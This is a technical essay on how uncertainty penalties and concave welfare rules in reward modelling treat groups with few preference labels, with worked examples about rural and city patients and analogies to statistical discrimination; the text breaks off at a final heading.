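# How pessimistic reward estimates affect groups with few preference labels

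## Preference data, reward models and the two kinds of caution

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's judgements. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same request, and each recorded choice is a preference label. The assistant learns to give the kind of answer that raters like, so it matters who the raters are. Suppose a regional health service wants one assistant for all its patients. City residents have supplied 900 labels and rural residents only 25, although half of the patients live in the countryside. The developers therefore know fairly well what city residents want but have only a rough idea of what rural residents want. They have to decide whether to allow for this uncertainty by lowering their estimates of how much rural residents like each answer. Doing so could reduce rural patients' influence over the assistant, give them priority because they now appear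 badly served, or change nothing.

We call a group sparse if developers must estimate its preferences from few or noisy labels. A sparse group can be large, and the rural residents here are half the population.

Two common methods lower the reward estimates for a group with few preference labels. One subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate. The other applies a function such as the logarithm to the estimates, which designers do to give more weight to people who are badly off, not to account for uncertainty.

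### From comparisons to a reward

Write u_g(a) for how good option a truly is for group g. An option can be a single answer or a whole policy, meaning a way of answering every request. Nobody observes u_g(a) directly. To get from choices to values, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(a rater from group g prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_g(a) − u_g(b)))

If the two options are equally good, the rater picks each half the time. If one is better by one point, the rater picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by three points, 95% of the time. Fitting software then searches for the values that make the recorded labels most probable. The resulting reward model predicts how good any new answer is. For group g, it gives answer a an estimated value û_g(a), with a standard error s_g(a), which is the typical size of the estimate's error.

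Standard errors shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. With 900 urban labels and 25 rural ones, the rural standard error is about six times the urban one (30/5), if the labels are otherwise alike. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) uses an error bound of this kind, in which the limit on how far a group's estimated reward may lie from the true one depends on that group's own label count.

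Developers then train the model to raise its average estimated reward, with a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this standard method. If β is the weight on the penalty and û is an answer's estimated reward, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by e^(û/β) and rescales. Small gaps in estimated reward can therefore have large effects. If the reference policy produces two answers equally often and their estimated rewards differ by half a point, the trained model produces the higher-scoring answer about 1.6 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 148 times as often at β = 0.1. A simpler method, best-of-N, leaves the model unchanged, draws N answers and outputs the one with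 the highest score.

### One reward or one per group

Most developers pool all their labels and fit a single reward. Here, 97% of the 925 labels come from the city, so the fit mostly reflects city tastes. According to Halpern and colleagues, in the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This is equivalent to an eighteenth-century voting rule in which each group's share of the vote is its share of the labels.

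The obvious repair is to count each rural label 36 times. It helps with the imbalance, but it leaves a second problem, which Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, show with three options. Half the population values A at 1, B at 1/2 and C at 0. The other half values them the other way round. Pool the comparisons and every pair splits evenly, so the pooled reward cannot tell the three options apart, and chance may select A or C and leave one half of the population with nothing. Fit one reward per group and B stands out as the option that gives everybody 1/2. (It stands out only to a rule that cares about distribution, since all three options have the same average.)

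Zhong and colleagues also simulated 24 parties, their word for groups or individuals with stable preferences, in three clusters that wanted different things. Half of the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. One pooled model weighted every comparison equally, so the parties that supplied more counted double; another gave every party the same total weight. Both still fell well short of the best available policy, even when the parties that supplied fewer comparisons provided 3,000 each. The simulation is stylised, built so that a single reward could not fit all three clusters, but it shows that reweighting can correct how much each party counts without recovering what each party wanted.

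With separate rewards, the rural reward is estimated from only 25 labels, a shortage that the pooled fit had hidden. Everything that follows assumes separate rewards, because a pooled reward has no û or s specific to the rural group.

### Turning several values into one decision

One assistant must still serve both groups, so the developers need a welfare function, a rule that turns the groups' values into a single number. Zhong and colleagues use the isoelastic family, which for M groups with positive values is

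W_α(u) = ( (u_1^α + … + u_M^α) / M )^(1/α), with α ≤ 1

Three members of the family recur. At α = 1 the formula is the plain average, which is the utilitarian rule. As α approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the Nash rule. As α falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum, the egalitarian rule, which counts only the worst-off group. Standard axioms give some reason to use this family. Cousins (2023) reports in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* that every welfare function satisfying them is a weighted version of such a mean, with an exponent of at most 1. The weights are a separate choice. Zhong and colleagues give all parties equal weight and state that this is a normative decision.

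The first two rows below use the values in an example from Halpern and colleagues; the third row adds a more tempting inequality.

| Value to city residents, rural residents | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 1 | 2 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 5, 1 | 3 | 2.24 | 1 |

The utilitarian rule scores the first two options the same, while the Nash and egalitarian rules rank the equal one higher. The Nash rule ranks the third option above the equal one, because the city residents' gain is large enough to make up for the rural residents' loss. The egalitarian rule ranks the equal option higher however large that gain is.

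Choosing the option with the highest W_α is the same as choosing the one with the highest average of φ(u_g), and this second form makes the later arguments easier to follow. Here φ(u) is log u for the Nash rule, u for the utilitarian rule, and u^α/α for every other α below 1. For every α below 1, φ is concave, meaning that each further unit of value adds less than the one before. The slope of φ at a group's value is that group's marginal weight, the amount by which the objective rises when the group's value rises slightly. Under the Nash rule the slope is 1/u, so in the third row a small gain for rural residents counts five times as much as the same gain for city residents.

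The Nash rule needs a zero point for the values, which comparisons don't provide. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only differences, so subtracting 0.7 from every value in the table would leave the probability of every label unchanged. But it would reverse the Nash rule's choice between the first and third rows, with the equal option now scoring 1.3 and the unequal one 1.14. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to keep all values positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant could lead to a different policy. Such shifts don't affect the utilitarian choice, but for the other rules, any claim about how "badly off" a sparse group is depends partly on the choice of zero.

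### Why designers subtract a margin

The formulas so far use the true values u, but developers have only the estimates û. The natural shortcut is to treat û as u and pick the option with the highest estimate.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than that estimate, even when no estimate is biased, because picking the maximum favours options that happen to be overestimated. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are each worth exactly zero. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

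Scarce data makes the problem worse because estimation errors are then large enough to determine which option looks best. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a predictive model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, but the treatment with the best predicted outcome has no benefit. The example is artificial, but ordinary linear regression on many variables also produces large errors where observations are few. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists earlier reports of the same failure in auctions and managerial decisions.

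Reward models are vulnerable to over-optimization because most of them output a single number with no measure of uncertainty, as *RewardUQ* (2026) points out. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. One answer has a slightly higher estimated reward than another, but its estimate is far less certain. Standard training still picks that answer, but they think the safer one is the more reasonable choice.

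The usual remedy is the lower confidence bound, or LCB:

LCB_g(a) = û_g(a) − k·s_g(a)

The multiple k sets the degree of caution. At k = 0 the formula returns the plain estimate. At k = 1.64, if errors follow a bell curve, the true value falls below the result only about one time in twenty. In the case from Barla and colleagues, suppose the uncertain answer has an estimate of 1.05 and a standard error of 0.6, and the safer one has an estimate of 1.00 and a standard error of 0.1. At k = 1 the bounds are 0.45 and 0.90, so the safer answer is chosen. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) applies the same idea to best-of-N, choosing the answer whose confidence interval has the highest lower end. It proves that the expected shortfall against the ideal choice shrinks with the square root of the number of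 labels.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how much a penalty of this form can help. They had a small language model answer school mathematics problems and used a reward model to choose among up to 512 attempts at each. Without the penalty, accuracy rose to 79.3% as the number of attempts grew, then fell to 71.5%, because a larger pool held more wrong answers that scored well. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 attempts.

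The uncertainty term Yu and colleagues use measures how unusual an answer looks compared with the model's typical output, and is not a standard error. Ranking answers by that term alone, with no reward score, still gave 80.3% at 512 attempts. Much of the benefit therefore came from preferring typical answers, which works well in arithmetic. The experiment does not show whether typical answers suit people whose preferences the data barely records.

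The LCB is one form of pessimism, the principle of choosing the option that does best under the worst estimate consistent with the data. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) compare other forms used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method described above. Some developers train several reward models and take the lowest score. Others take the average score and subtract a multiple of the variance. This resembles an LCB, but when the standard error halves, the LCB's penalty halves while the variance penalty drops to a quarter. All of these methods need a measure of spread, which Hahami and colleagues note an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model does not supply.

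### Two kinds of caution

Both φ and k·s make an objective more cautious, but for different reasons. The curve φ reflects a view about inequality between people, so it would still apply if the developers knew every u exactly. The margin k·s accounts for uncertainty in the estimates and shrinks as labels accumulate. If rural residents had another 875 labels, their margin would shrink to about the size of the city residents', but a concave φ would still favour them if the assistant served them worse.

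Zhong and colleagues keep the two apart in their reasoning and then use both. Their procedure judges each candidate policy by its Nash welfare under the least favourable group rewards that the labels permit. Since welfare rises with every group's value, this comes to replacing each group's estimate with its own lowest plausible value and applying the Nash rule to the results. The sparse group's value drops furthest. (A concave φ lowers the average score of a noisy estimate even when k is zero, which is one more reason people confuse the two.)

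A lower score can help or hurt the group, depending on where the margin falls. Suppose the margin lowers the rural residents' value from 2 to 1 whatever the assistant does. Under the Nash rule, their marginal weight doubles, so small gains for them count for more. But if the margin falls mainly on the style of answer that rural residents prefer, because hardly anyone has rated it, that style's score drops relative to one that city raters have judged hundreds of times.

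This leads to three positions. The first is that pessimism harms groups with few labels, because the options that would serve them best often have the least evidence behind them. The second is that pessimism protects these groups, because a low bound guards them against options that only seem to suit them and makes a welfare rule that favours the worse-off give them more weight. The third, which is closest to the position of Mukherjee and colleagues, is that the quality of the estimates matters more than the penalty, so developers should use everyone's labels to learn what the groups have in common and save the scarce labels for learning what sets a group apart.

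## How noise lowers a group's score

Suppose 60% of urban residents and 60% of rural residents prefer a new answer to the assistant's current one. The developers use this share, the answer's approval, as its value, so u = 0.6 for each group. All 900 urban labels and all 25 rural labels record this comparison, so any systematic difference between the groups' scores must come from the number of labels.

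The developers estimate approval as the share of labels that favour the new answer. With n labels, the standard error of that share is √(u(1 − u)/n), which is about 0.016 for the city and 0.098 for the countryside. Both estimates are unbiased, averaging 0.6 over all the datasets the developers could have collected. A concave transform and a lower confidence bound each still give the rural group a lower score than the city group, but the two methods produce gaps of very different sizes.

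### Why a curve turns noise into a loss

If the rural estimate always missed by exactly one standard error, landing on 0.698 half the time and 0.502 the other half, its average would still be 0.6. Under the logarithm, however, the high estimate would raise the rural score by 0.151 and the low one would reduce it by 0.178, so the average score would fall by a little over 0.013. This loss is called the Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality, the theorem that the average of a concave function cannot exceed the function of the average.

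To get the gap for any smooth φ, approximate φ near the true value:

φ(û) ≈ φ(u) + φ′(u)·(û − u) + ½φ″(u)·(û − u)²

Over many datasets the error û − u averages zero, so the middle term drops out, and the squared error averages s². Writing E for the average over datasets, that leaves

E[φ(û)] ≈ φ(u) + ½φ″(u)s²

The second derivative φ″ measures how sharply φ bends and is negative for a concave function, so noise lowers the average score. For the logarithm, φ″(u) = −1/u², so the gap is s²/(2u²). At an approval of 0.6, this is 1/(3n), or about 0.0004 for the city and 0.013 for the countryside.

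The gap also depends on how strongly the welfare function favours people who are worse off. Dividing the gap by the slope φ′(u) converts it into points of approval. For the isoelastic family, this gives a loss of (1 − α)s²/(2u). The rural group loses nothing under the utilitarian rule, 0.008 under the Nash rule and 0.016 at α = −1.

The gap is hard to notice in a single dataset because the rural log score is typically off by about 0.16 in either direction, and the gap is only a slight bias in those errors. It has a more direct effect when developers deliberately average over a range of plausible rural values. They can apply φ to each value and average the results, instead of using one rural estimate. The gap then lowers the rural group's score in every decision.

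The order of the two steps can change which option wins, as Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, show with two users. One policy tosses a coin and gives everything to one user or the other. Each user averages 0.5, so the Nash welfare of the averages is 0.5, but the Nash welfare of every actual run is zero. Another policy gives both users slightly less than 0.5 every time. It loses narrowly if one averages first and wins easily if one applies the welfare function first, which is what Fan and colleagues do. The variation there comes from the policy's own coin and not from measurement, but Jensen's inequality is the same. (Whether the two kinds of variation deserve the same treatment depends on what φ is meant to express.)

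Rui, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Fair Influence Maximization*, met the gap in a planning problem. A health campaign can brief only a few people directly and needs the news to spread fairly across communities. Their objective takes the share of each community that hears the news, raises it to a power between 0 and 1, and adds up the results, weighted by community size. Simulations give an unbiased estimate of each share, but raising that estimate to the power gives a biased one. (One sentence of theirs has the result too high. The inequality they cite makes it too low.)

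The remedy is to rewrite the concave power as a series of whole-number powers of 1 − u, the share the news doesn't reach, and estimate each of those powers without bias. The estimate of the square is the proportion of pairs of labels in which both go against the new answer. If 10 of the 25 rural labels go against it, that proportion is 0.15, whereas squaring the observed share of 0.4 gives 0.16.

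### The margin costs more and shrinks more slowly

The table sets the LCB margin at k = 2 beside the Jensen gap.

| | City, 900 labels | Countryside, 25 labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.016 | 0.098 | 6 |
| Jensen gap under the logarithm | 0.0004 | 0.013 | 36 |
| The same gap in points of approval | 0.0002 | 0.008 | 36 |
| LCB margin at k = 2 | 0.033 | 0.196 | 6 |
| Approval after the margin | 0.567 | 0.404 | |

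The margin lowers the rural group's score about 24 times as much as the curve does. The gap depends on s², so it shrinks as 1/n, while the margin depends on s and shrinks only as 1/√n. If the developers collected another 75 rural labels, the gap would fall to a quarter of its size, but the margin would only halve, to 0.098. They would need about 330 rural labels to bring the gap below 0.001, and 900 to bring the margin down to the city's 0.033.

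The gap is 36 times as large for the countryside as for the city, while the margin is only six times as large, but the gap is still very small even for the countryside. A developer who uses a Nash objective and sees the score of a group with few labels drop sharply should check k first, at least while approval is well above zero.

### When the gap stops being small

The approximation works when the standard error is small compared with the value. For approval rates, the gap under the logarithm is (1 − u)/(2un), which rises steeply as u falls. If only 5% of each group preferred the new answer, the formula would give a gap of 0.01 for the city and 0.38 for the countryside. But the formula fails for the countryside at that rate, because with 25 labels there is a 28% chance that none favours the new answer, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

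Strictly speaking, the average log score is minus infinity for any number of labels, because there is always some chance that every label goes the wrong way. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) makes this point about fitting models of human behaviour to data. At an approval of 0.6 this hardly matters, since 25 rural labels would all go against the new answer only about once in nine billion datasets. At an approval of 0.05 it happens often. The paper compares the problem to losing 100 bets in a row on a slot machine. The gambler can infer that the chance of winning is probably below 1%, but cannot tell 0.1% from 0.01%. The difference hardly affects the expected winnings, but it changes the logarithm a lot.

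Developers who use the Nash rule therefore have to avoid taking log 0, and their choice of method affects the sparse group most. One option is to replace m successes in M draws by (m + 1)/(M + 1), as van Opheusden and colleagues do. If the developers do this for the answer with 5% approval, the bias changes sign. The rural log score is then too high by 0.43 on average, as if approval were nearly 8% instead of 5%, while the city's is too high by only 0.01. The bias becomes small only when the number of labels is well above 1/u, which is 20 here.

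If the number of labels is fixed in advance, no formula can remove the bias from the logarithm, because the average of any formula over n yes-or-no labels is a polynomial in u and the logarithm isn't one. Changing the rule for when to stop collecting labels removes the bias. van Opheusden and colleagues draw until the first success. If that takes K draws, they record −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)), or zero if the first draw succeeds, and the average of this quantity is exactly log u. The health service would ask rural residents one at a time until somebody preferred the new answer, then start again. At 60% approval, 25 labels would cover about 15 rounds, and the average of their recorded values would be nearly as precise as the ordinary estimate, without the bias.

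Under the Nash rule, one group's near-zero value can also make the estimate of everyone's welfare inaccurate. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, considers two groups, one with a value of exactly 1 and the other with approval u, so that Nash welfare is √u. If u = 0.01, true welfare is 0.1, but 25 labels from the second group will include no approvals 78% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. In those cases, an error of 0.01 in one group's approval causes an error of 0.1 in welfare. Unequal weights can make the welfare error larger. If the second group has only a tenth of the weight, true welfare is 0.63, but the estimate in those same datasets is still zero. Cousins proves that when weights can vary, no fixed number of labels guarantees a given accuracy in every case.

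A margin makes zeros more common. At k = 2 with 25 labels, any estimate below about 0.14 has a bound at or below zero. Cousins raises negative bounds to zero, which keeps the formula defined. But Nash welfare is then zero whatever the city residents get, so the rule can no longer rank the options in that region. A small positive floor restores the ranking. The floor's height matters because the logarithm is −4.6 at 0.01 and −6.9 at 0.001.

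*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) illustrates how much the floor matters. It approximates a population's average log value from a few moments (the average value, the average square and so on), assuming every value lies within a known interval. With two moments, the error is at most 0.04 if the top of the interval is four times the bottom. If the top is a hundred times the bottom, the bound is 2.0, which is too loose to be useful.

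### A lower score can carry a larger weight

So far noise has only cost the rural group. But developers choose between options, and when an option helps one group slightly at the other's expense, what counts is each group's marginal weight, the slope of φ at its value. The expansion used for the score works for the slope too:

E[φ′(û)] ≈ φ′(u) + ½φ‴(u)s²

The third derivative φ‴ is positive for the logarithm and for every other isoelastic φ with α below 1. Noise therefore raises a group's average weight while lowering its average score. Economists use the same property to explain why people save more when their future income becomes less certain, since an extra pound is worth more on average if bad years are possible. Here, noise alone adds only 2.7% to the rural weight and less than 0.1% to the city's.

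A fixed margin has a much larger effect. Under the Nash rule, a group's weight is one divided by its value, which the developers now take from the lower bounds. The rural group's weight is 1/0.404, or 2.48, and the city group's is 1/0.567, or 1.76. The rural group has the lower score but about 1.4 times the city group's weight, even though both groups truly value the answer at 0.6.

This can reverse a decision. Suppose a change to the assistant would raise rural approval by 0.02 and lower city approval by 0.025. If the plain estimates are 0.6 for both groups, the Nash rule rejects the change because city approval falls more than rural approval rises. If the bounds replace the plain estimates, the rural gain adds 0.048 to the objective and the city loss subtracts 0.045, so the rule accepts the change.

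The result assumes that φ is curved and that the margin is the same for every option. Under the utilitarian rule, the slope is the same everywhere, so such a margin lowers all the options' totals equally and doesn't change their ranking. The egalitarian rule, at the other extreme, puts all the weight on the group with the lowest bound.

### Pessimism written as a concave average

Hahami and colleagues show that a common form of pessimism is itself a concave average, so the curve and the margin can be a single operation.

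They start with a reward r that is uncertain, with some distribution p of plausible values, and imagine an opponent who may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q. The opponent pays a price for the change, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far Q departs from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total of average reward plus price that the opponent can reach. The opponent's best choice multiplies the probability of each value r by e^(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts weight towards low rewards. Putting that choice back into the total gives

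pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E now averages over the plausible rewards. Economists and actuaries know this as the entropic risk measure.

The formula applies the concave function φ(r) = −exp(−r/β) to each plausible reward, averages the results and converts the average back into units of reward. A designer averse to inequality would apply the same steps to people's values instead of plausible rewards. Readers therefore can't tell from the number alone whether a designer was worried about error or about unfairness.

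If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2β). As β grows, the penalty for changes becomes too large for the opponent to make any, and the result approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the result approaches the worst value that p allows. Averaging several reward models, subtracting a multiple of their variance and taking their minimum are versions of one formula with different assumptions about β and the shape of p, though many developers treat them as rival methods.

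Like the Jensen gap, the penalty σ²/(2β) depends on the variance. At β = 0.1, it lowers the rural group's score of 0.6 by 0.048 and the city group's score by 0.001. To match an LCB with k = 2, β would have to be 0.025 for the rural group and 0.004 for the city group. No single β makes the two methods agree for both groups, so a developer who switches methods changes how the groups compare even if the average penalty stays the same.

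The exponential curve suits Bradley–Terry rewards better than the logarithm does, because it needs no zero point and those rewards don't have one. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the result, so the penalty for noise doesn't depend on how well off a group is. Under the logarithm, the same amount of noise lowers a badly served group's score more than a well served group's.

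The algebra does not require uncertainty to lower the reward. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version in which uncertainty raises it, by treating the true reward as an unknown quantity and averaging over it within the standard training objective. The result is β log E[exp(r/β)], which equals μ + σ²/(2β) for a bell curve. At β = 0.1, this would give the rural group a score of 0.648 instead of 0.552. The researchers prefer the pessimistic version because trained models exploit errors in the reward. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns how models behave under training and is not evidence about what rural residents are likely to want.

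### Few raters can also raise a score

All of these formulas need an average over some distribution, but in practice developers have only a few draws from it, such as several reward models or several raters from one group. With few draws, the bias is reversed and the result is too high on average.

Suppose half of a group values an option at 1 and the other half at 0, and the developers score the option by its value to the worst-off member. The true minimum is 0. With two raters chosen at random, there is a one-in-four chance that both come from the satisfied half, so the lowest rating averages 0.25. With ten raters, it averages about 0.001. The entropic formula also overestimates the score when there are few raters, but by less.

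| Rule | Two raters | Ten raters | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropic formula, β = 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Minimum | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0 |

The upward bias comes from converting the average back into units of reward. The average of exp(−r/β) over the raters is unbiased for any number of raters, but the conversion, −β log, is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the result is too high on average. This happens because a cautious rule depends heavily on the lowest values, and a small sample often misses them.

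More data can be slow to reduce this bias. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) simulates an insurer that sets premiums with the entropic formula. The average loss was 2.4. At the strongest risk aversion tested, the correct premium was about 3.3, but estimates from 500 past losses still fell well short of it, because rare large losses dominate the exponential and a sample may contain few or none of them. The equivalent here would be a small minority of rural residents for whom an answer is useless. Sadana and colleagues correct the bias by fitting a distribution to the losses, simulating new samples from it and measuring the shortfall. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit didn't correct enough, so they used fitting methods that emphasize the extreme losses.

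For small sets of reward models, Hahami and colleagues recommend the bell-curve version, μ − σ²/(2β), with the mean and variance estimated from the draws. This avoids the upward bias if the distribution is a bell curve. But with five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%. When the distribution has two peaks, the result can also be lower than any value in the data. For the divided group in the table, the result would be −0.125, although nobody values the option below 0.

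Economists who measure income inequality have studied this problem for longer. A sample of one person shows no inequality at all, and small samples generally show too little. *Closed-form formulas for the biases of the Theil and Atkinson index estimators* (Vila and Saulo, 2025) calculates the error exactly for incomes that follow a gamma distribution. Its version of the Atkinson index is the proportion by which the geometric mean falls below the ordinary mean. For the exponential distribution, which is a type of gamma distribution, the true index is 0.44, but the average estimate is 0.21 from two people, 0.39 from ten and 0.42 from 25. When the estimated index is too low, the geometric mean looks too high relative to the ordinary mean, so Nash welfare within the group looks better than it is.

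De Nicolò, Ferrante and Pacei (2021), in *Mind the Income Gap*, find that the direction of the error is certain for only one of the measures they study, the mean log deviation, which is the logarithm of average income minus the average logarithm of income. Its bias is −V/(2μ²), where V is the variance of the estimated mean and μ is the true mean. The bias is again the Jensen gap of the logarithm. The average of the logarithms is unbiased, but the logarithm of the noisy mean is too low on average, so the difference is too small. For the Atkinson and Theil indices, the bias can go either way, depending on the shape of the distribution. De Nicolò and colleagues also warn that an apparent difference in inequality between two places may be due only to different sample sizes. A developer who compares how divided rural and city residents are over an answer runs the same risk.

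When a group has few raters, a concave average across its own members tends to raise its score, while a concave transform of its noisy mean lowers it. Developers who use the first within groups and the second between them can work out which effect is larger if they know each rater's own value. If the rule between groups is more averse to inequality than the rule within them, having few raters lowers a group's score on average, and if it is less averse, having few raters raises it. With a geometric mean within groups and a logarithm between them, the two biases cancel exactly, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the raters' values.

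## The case that pessimism harms groups with few labels

Rural residents influence the assistant only through their preference labels. These labels change little where rural and city residents want the same things, because 900 city labels already show those preferences. They matter most where the two groups differ and only rural labels provide evidence of what rural residents want. Since there are few rural labels, a lower confidence bound is likely to discount the answers that only those labels could have shown rural residents to prefer.

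The usual way of collecting labels adds to the problem, because raters mostly compare answers that the current model produces, and a model trained largely on city labels seldom produces answers that suit rural patients. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes how penalties for uncertainty steer a policy towards actions with more predictable outcomes. For the health service, those actions are mostly answers in the style city residents like.

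### When the margin cancels

Suppose the developers use the utilitarian rule and give each group g a weight w_g. With a margin for uncertainty, the score of option a is

S(a) = Σ w_g·(û_g(a) − k·s_g(a))

where Σ means adding over the groups. Subtracting A's score from B's gives

S(B) − S(A) = Σ w_g·(û_g(B) − û_g(A)) − k·Σ w_g·(s_g(B) − s_g(A))

The first sum is B's lead on the plain estimates, and the second is B's extra uncertainty. If each group's standard error is the same for every option, every term in the second sum is zero, so k doesn't affect the ranking, whether the rural standard error is six or sixty times the city's. When the groups' estimates are summed, a margin can harm a group only if it differs between options.

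Under this equation, if B leads on the plain estimates but is more uncertain overall, pessimism changes the decision to A once k exceeds B's lead divided by B's extra uncertainty.

The same cancellation occurs in standard training against a reference policy. Subtracting the same amount from the reward of every answer to a request shrinks all the multipliers e^(û/β) by the same factor, which cancels when the answers' probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

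The same algebra applies to optimistic reward estimates. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes recent methods that add a bonus so that the reward model overestimates uncertain answers and the assistant tries them. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that under the standard penalty a common form of this bonus amounts to a constant, so adding it doesn't change the trained model.

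### An option with thin evidence

Suppose the health service later must choose between two versions of its assistant. Option A resembles the current one. Option B says more about what patients can safely do at home before making a long trip to a clinic. City residents value A at 0.60 and B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.02 on each. Rural residents value A at 0.40, with a standard error of 0.05, and B at 0.70, with a standard error of 0.15. If these values are approval rates, the standard errors correspond to about 600 city labels on each option, 96 rural labels on A and nine on B.

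The groups count equally, so the developers can add their lower bounds:

| k | B | A | A, if its rural standard error were also 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 2.5 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

B leads by 0.25 on the plain estimates and has 0.10 more uncertainty, so the options tie at k = 2.5 and A wins above that. In the last column, rural residents have as few labels on A as on B. They then have fewer labels in total, yet B wins at every k.

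Between k = 2.5 and k = 3, the rural bounds taken alone still favour B. At k = 2.5 they are 0.325 for B and 0.275 for A, so the margin has cut the rural preference for B from 0.30 to 0.05, just enough to balance the city residents' preference for A. The rural group loses the decision because the developers still believe it prefers B but now treat that preference as weak.

Many developers would set k at 2 or below, where B is still chosen, but that result depends on the group's weight. If rural residents have a share w of the total weight and city residents have the rest, the tie comes at k = 3.5 − 0.5/w. With a fifth of the weight instead of half, rural residents would lose B at any k above 1. Pessimism is therefore most likely to harm a group that is small and has few labels.

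An equal margin can also do harm if the developers set a floor of zero on scores, as Cousins does. With a rural standard error of 0.15 on both options, A's rural bound stops falling when it reaches zero at k = 2.7, while B's keeps falling, so A wins above k = 4.3. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which pessimism assigns each answer the lowest reward the data allow. Two answers both receive zero, so the rule cannot identify the good one.

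### Risk-averse employers

Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, consider employers who cannot see a worker's ability q and rely on a test score y, which equals q plus random error. The test is less reliable for one group. Their example compares Black and white workers, and they assume both groups have the same average ability α.

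An employer who wants the best prediction of ability uses

E(q | y) = (1 − γ)·α + γ·y

where γ, the test's reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. The less reliable the test, the closer the prediction stays to the group average. High scorers in the group with the noisier test therefore earn less than equally high scorers in the other group, and low scorers earn more. The differences balance out, so average pay is the same for both groups. Noise alone, in this model, does not discriminate against a group as a whole.

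Aversion to risk changes that. If employers' satisfaction follows an exponential curve, they choose the workers with the highest

E(q | y) − k·Var(q | y)

This is the bell-curve formula that Hahami and colleagues derive for rewards, with k in place of 1/(2β). Suppose ability has a variance of 1 in both groups, the test's reliability is 0.8 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, and k is 0.5. The discount for risk is then 0.10 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so the second group earns 0.15 less on average for the same ability. *Statistical Discrimination in Labor Markets*, a laboratory study, calls this second-moment discrimination, because employers respond to the variance of productivity, not its average. Picault (2016), in *Risk-Averse Managers, Labour Market Structures, Public Policies and Discrimination*, models managers who consider that variance both when they set wages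 and when they hire.

Aigner and Cain doubted that the discount was large in practice. They thought pay gaps of perhaps 10 to 30 percent between workers with the same schooling were too big for risk aversion to explain. Large firms can spread the risk of a bad hire over many workers, the least cautious employers will bid up the wages of undervalued workers, and a large discount would create a market for better tests.

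These checks are weaker for the health service. It spreads its risk over many answers, but the errors in its rural estimates come from the same few labels, so they don't average out. Rural patients have no competing assistant whose developers might value their preferences more highly. More rural labels would be the equivalent of a better test, but the service must decide to pay for them.

Aigner and Cain also describe a harm that can occur without risk aversion. Suppose employers hire only people whose predicted ability is above average, and the test is perfect for white workers and useless for Black workers. Half of the white workers qualify, but no Black workers do, because every Black worker's predicted ability equals the group average. Choosing a single best option similarly requires a high estimate, so having little evidence can put an option at a disadvantage even at k = 0 if the developers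 pull uncertain estimates towards an average.

Evidence from lending suggests that differences in precision can matter more than Aigner and Cain expected. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to property and mortgage data. They estimate that the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority mortgage applicants as for others. In their model of the market, making the scores equally precise would remove up to half of the gap in approval rates. Fitting a separate scoring model for each group, or giving the minority group more weight, hardly improved precision. Blattner and Nelson trace much of the difference in precision to the credit records themselves, including files with few loans or a short history.

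### Applicants are selected, raters are consulted

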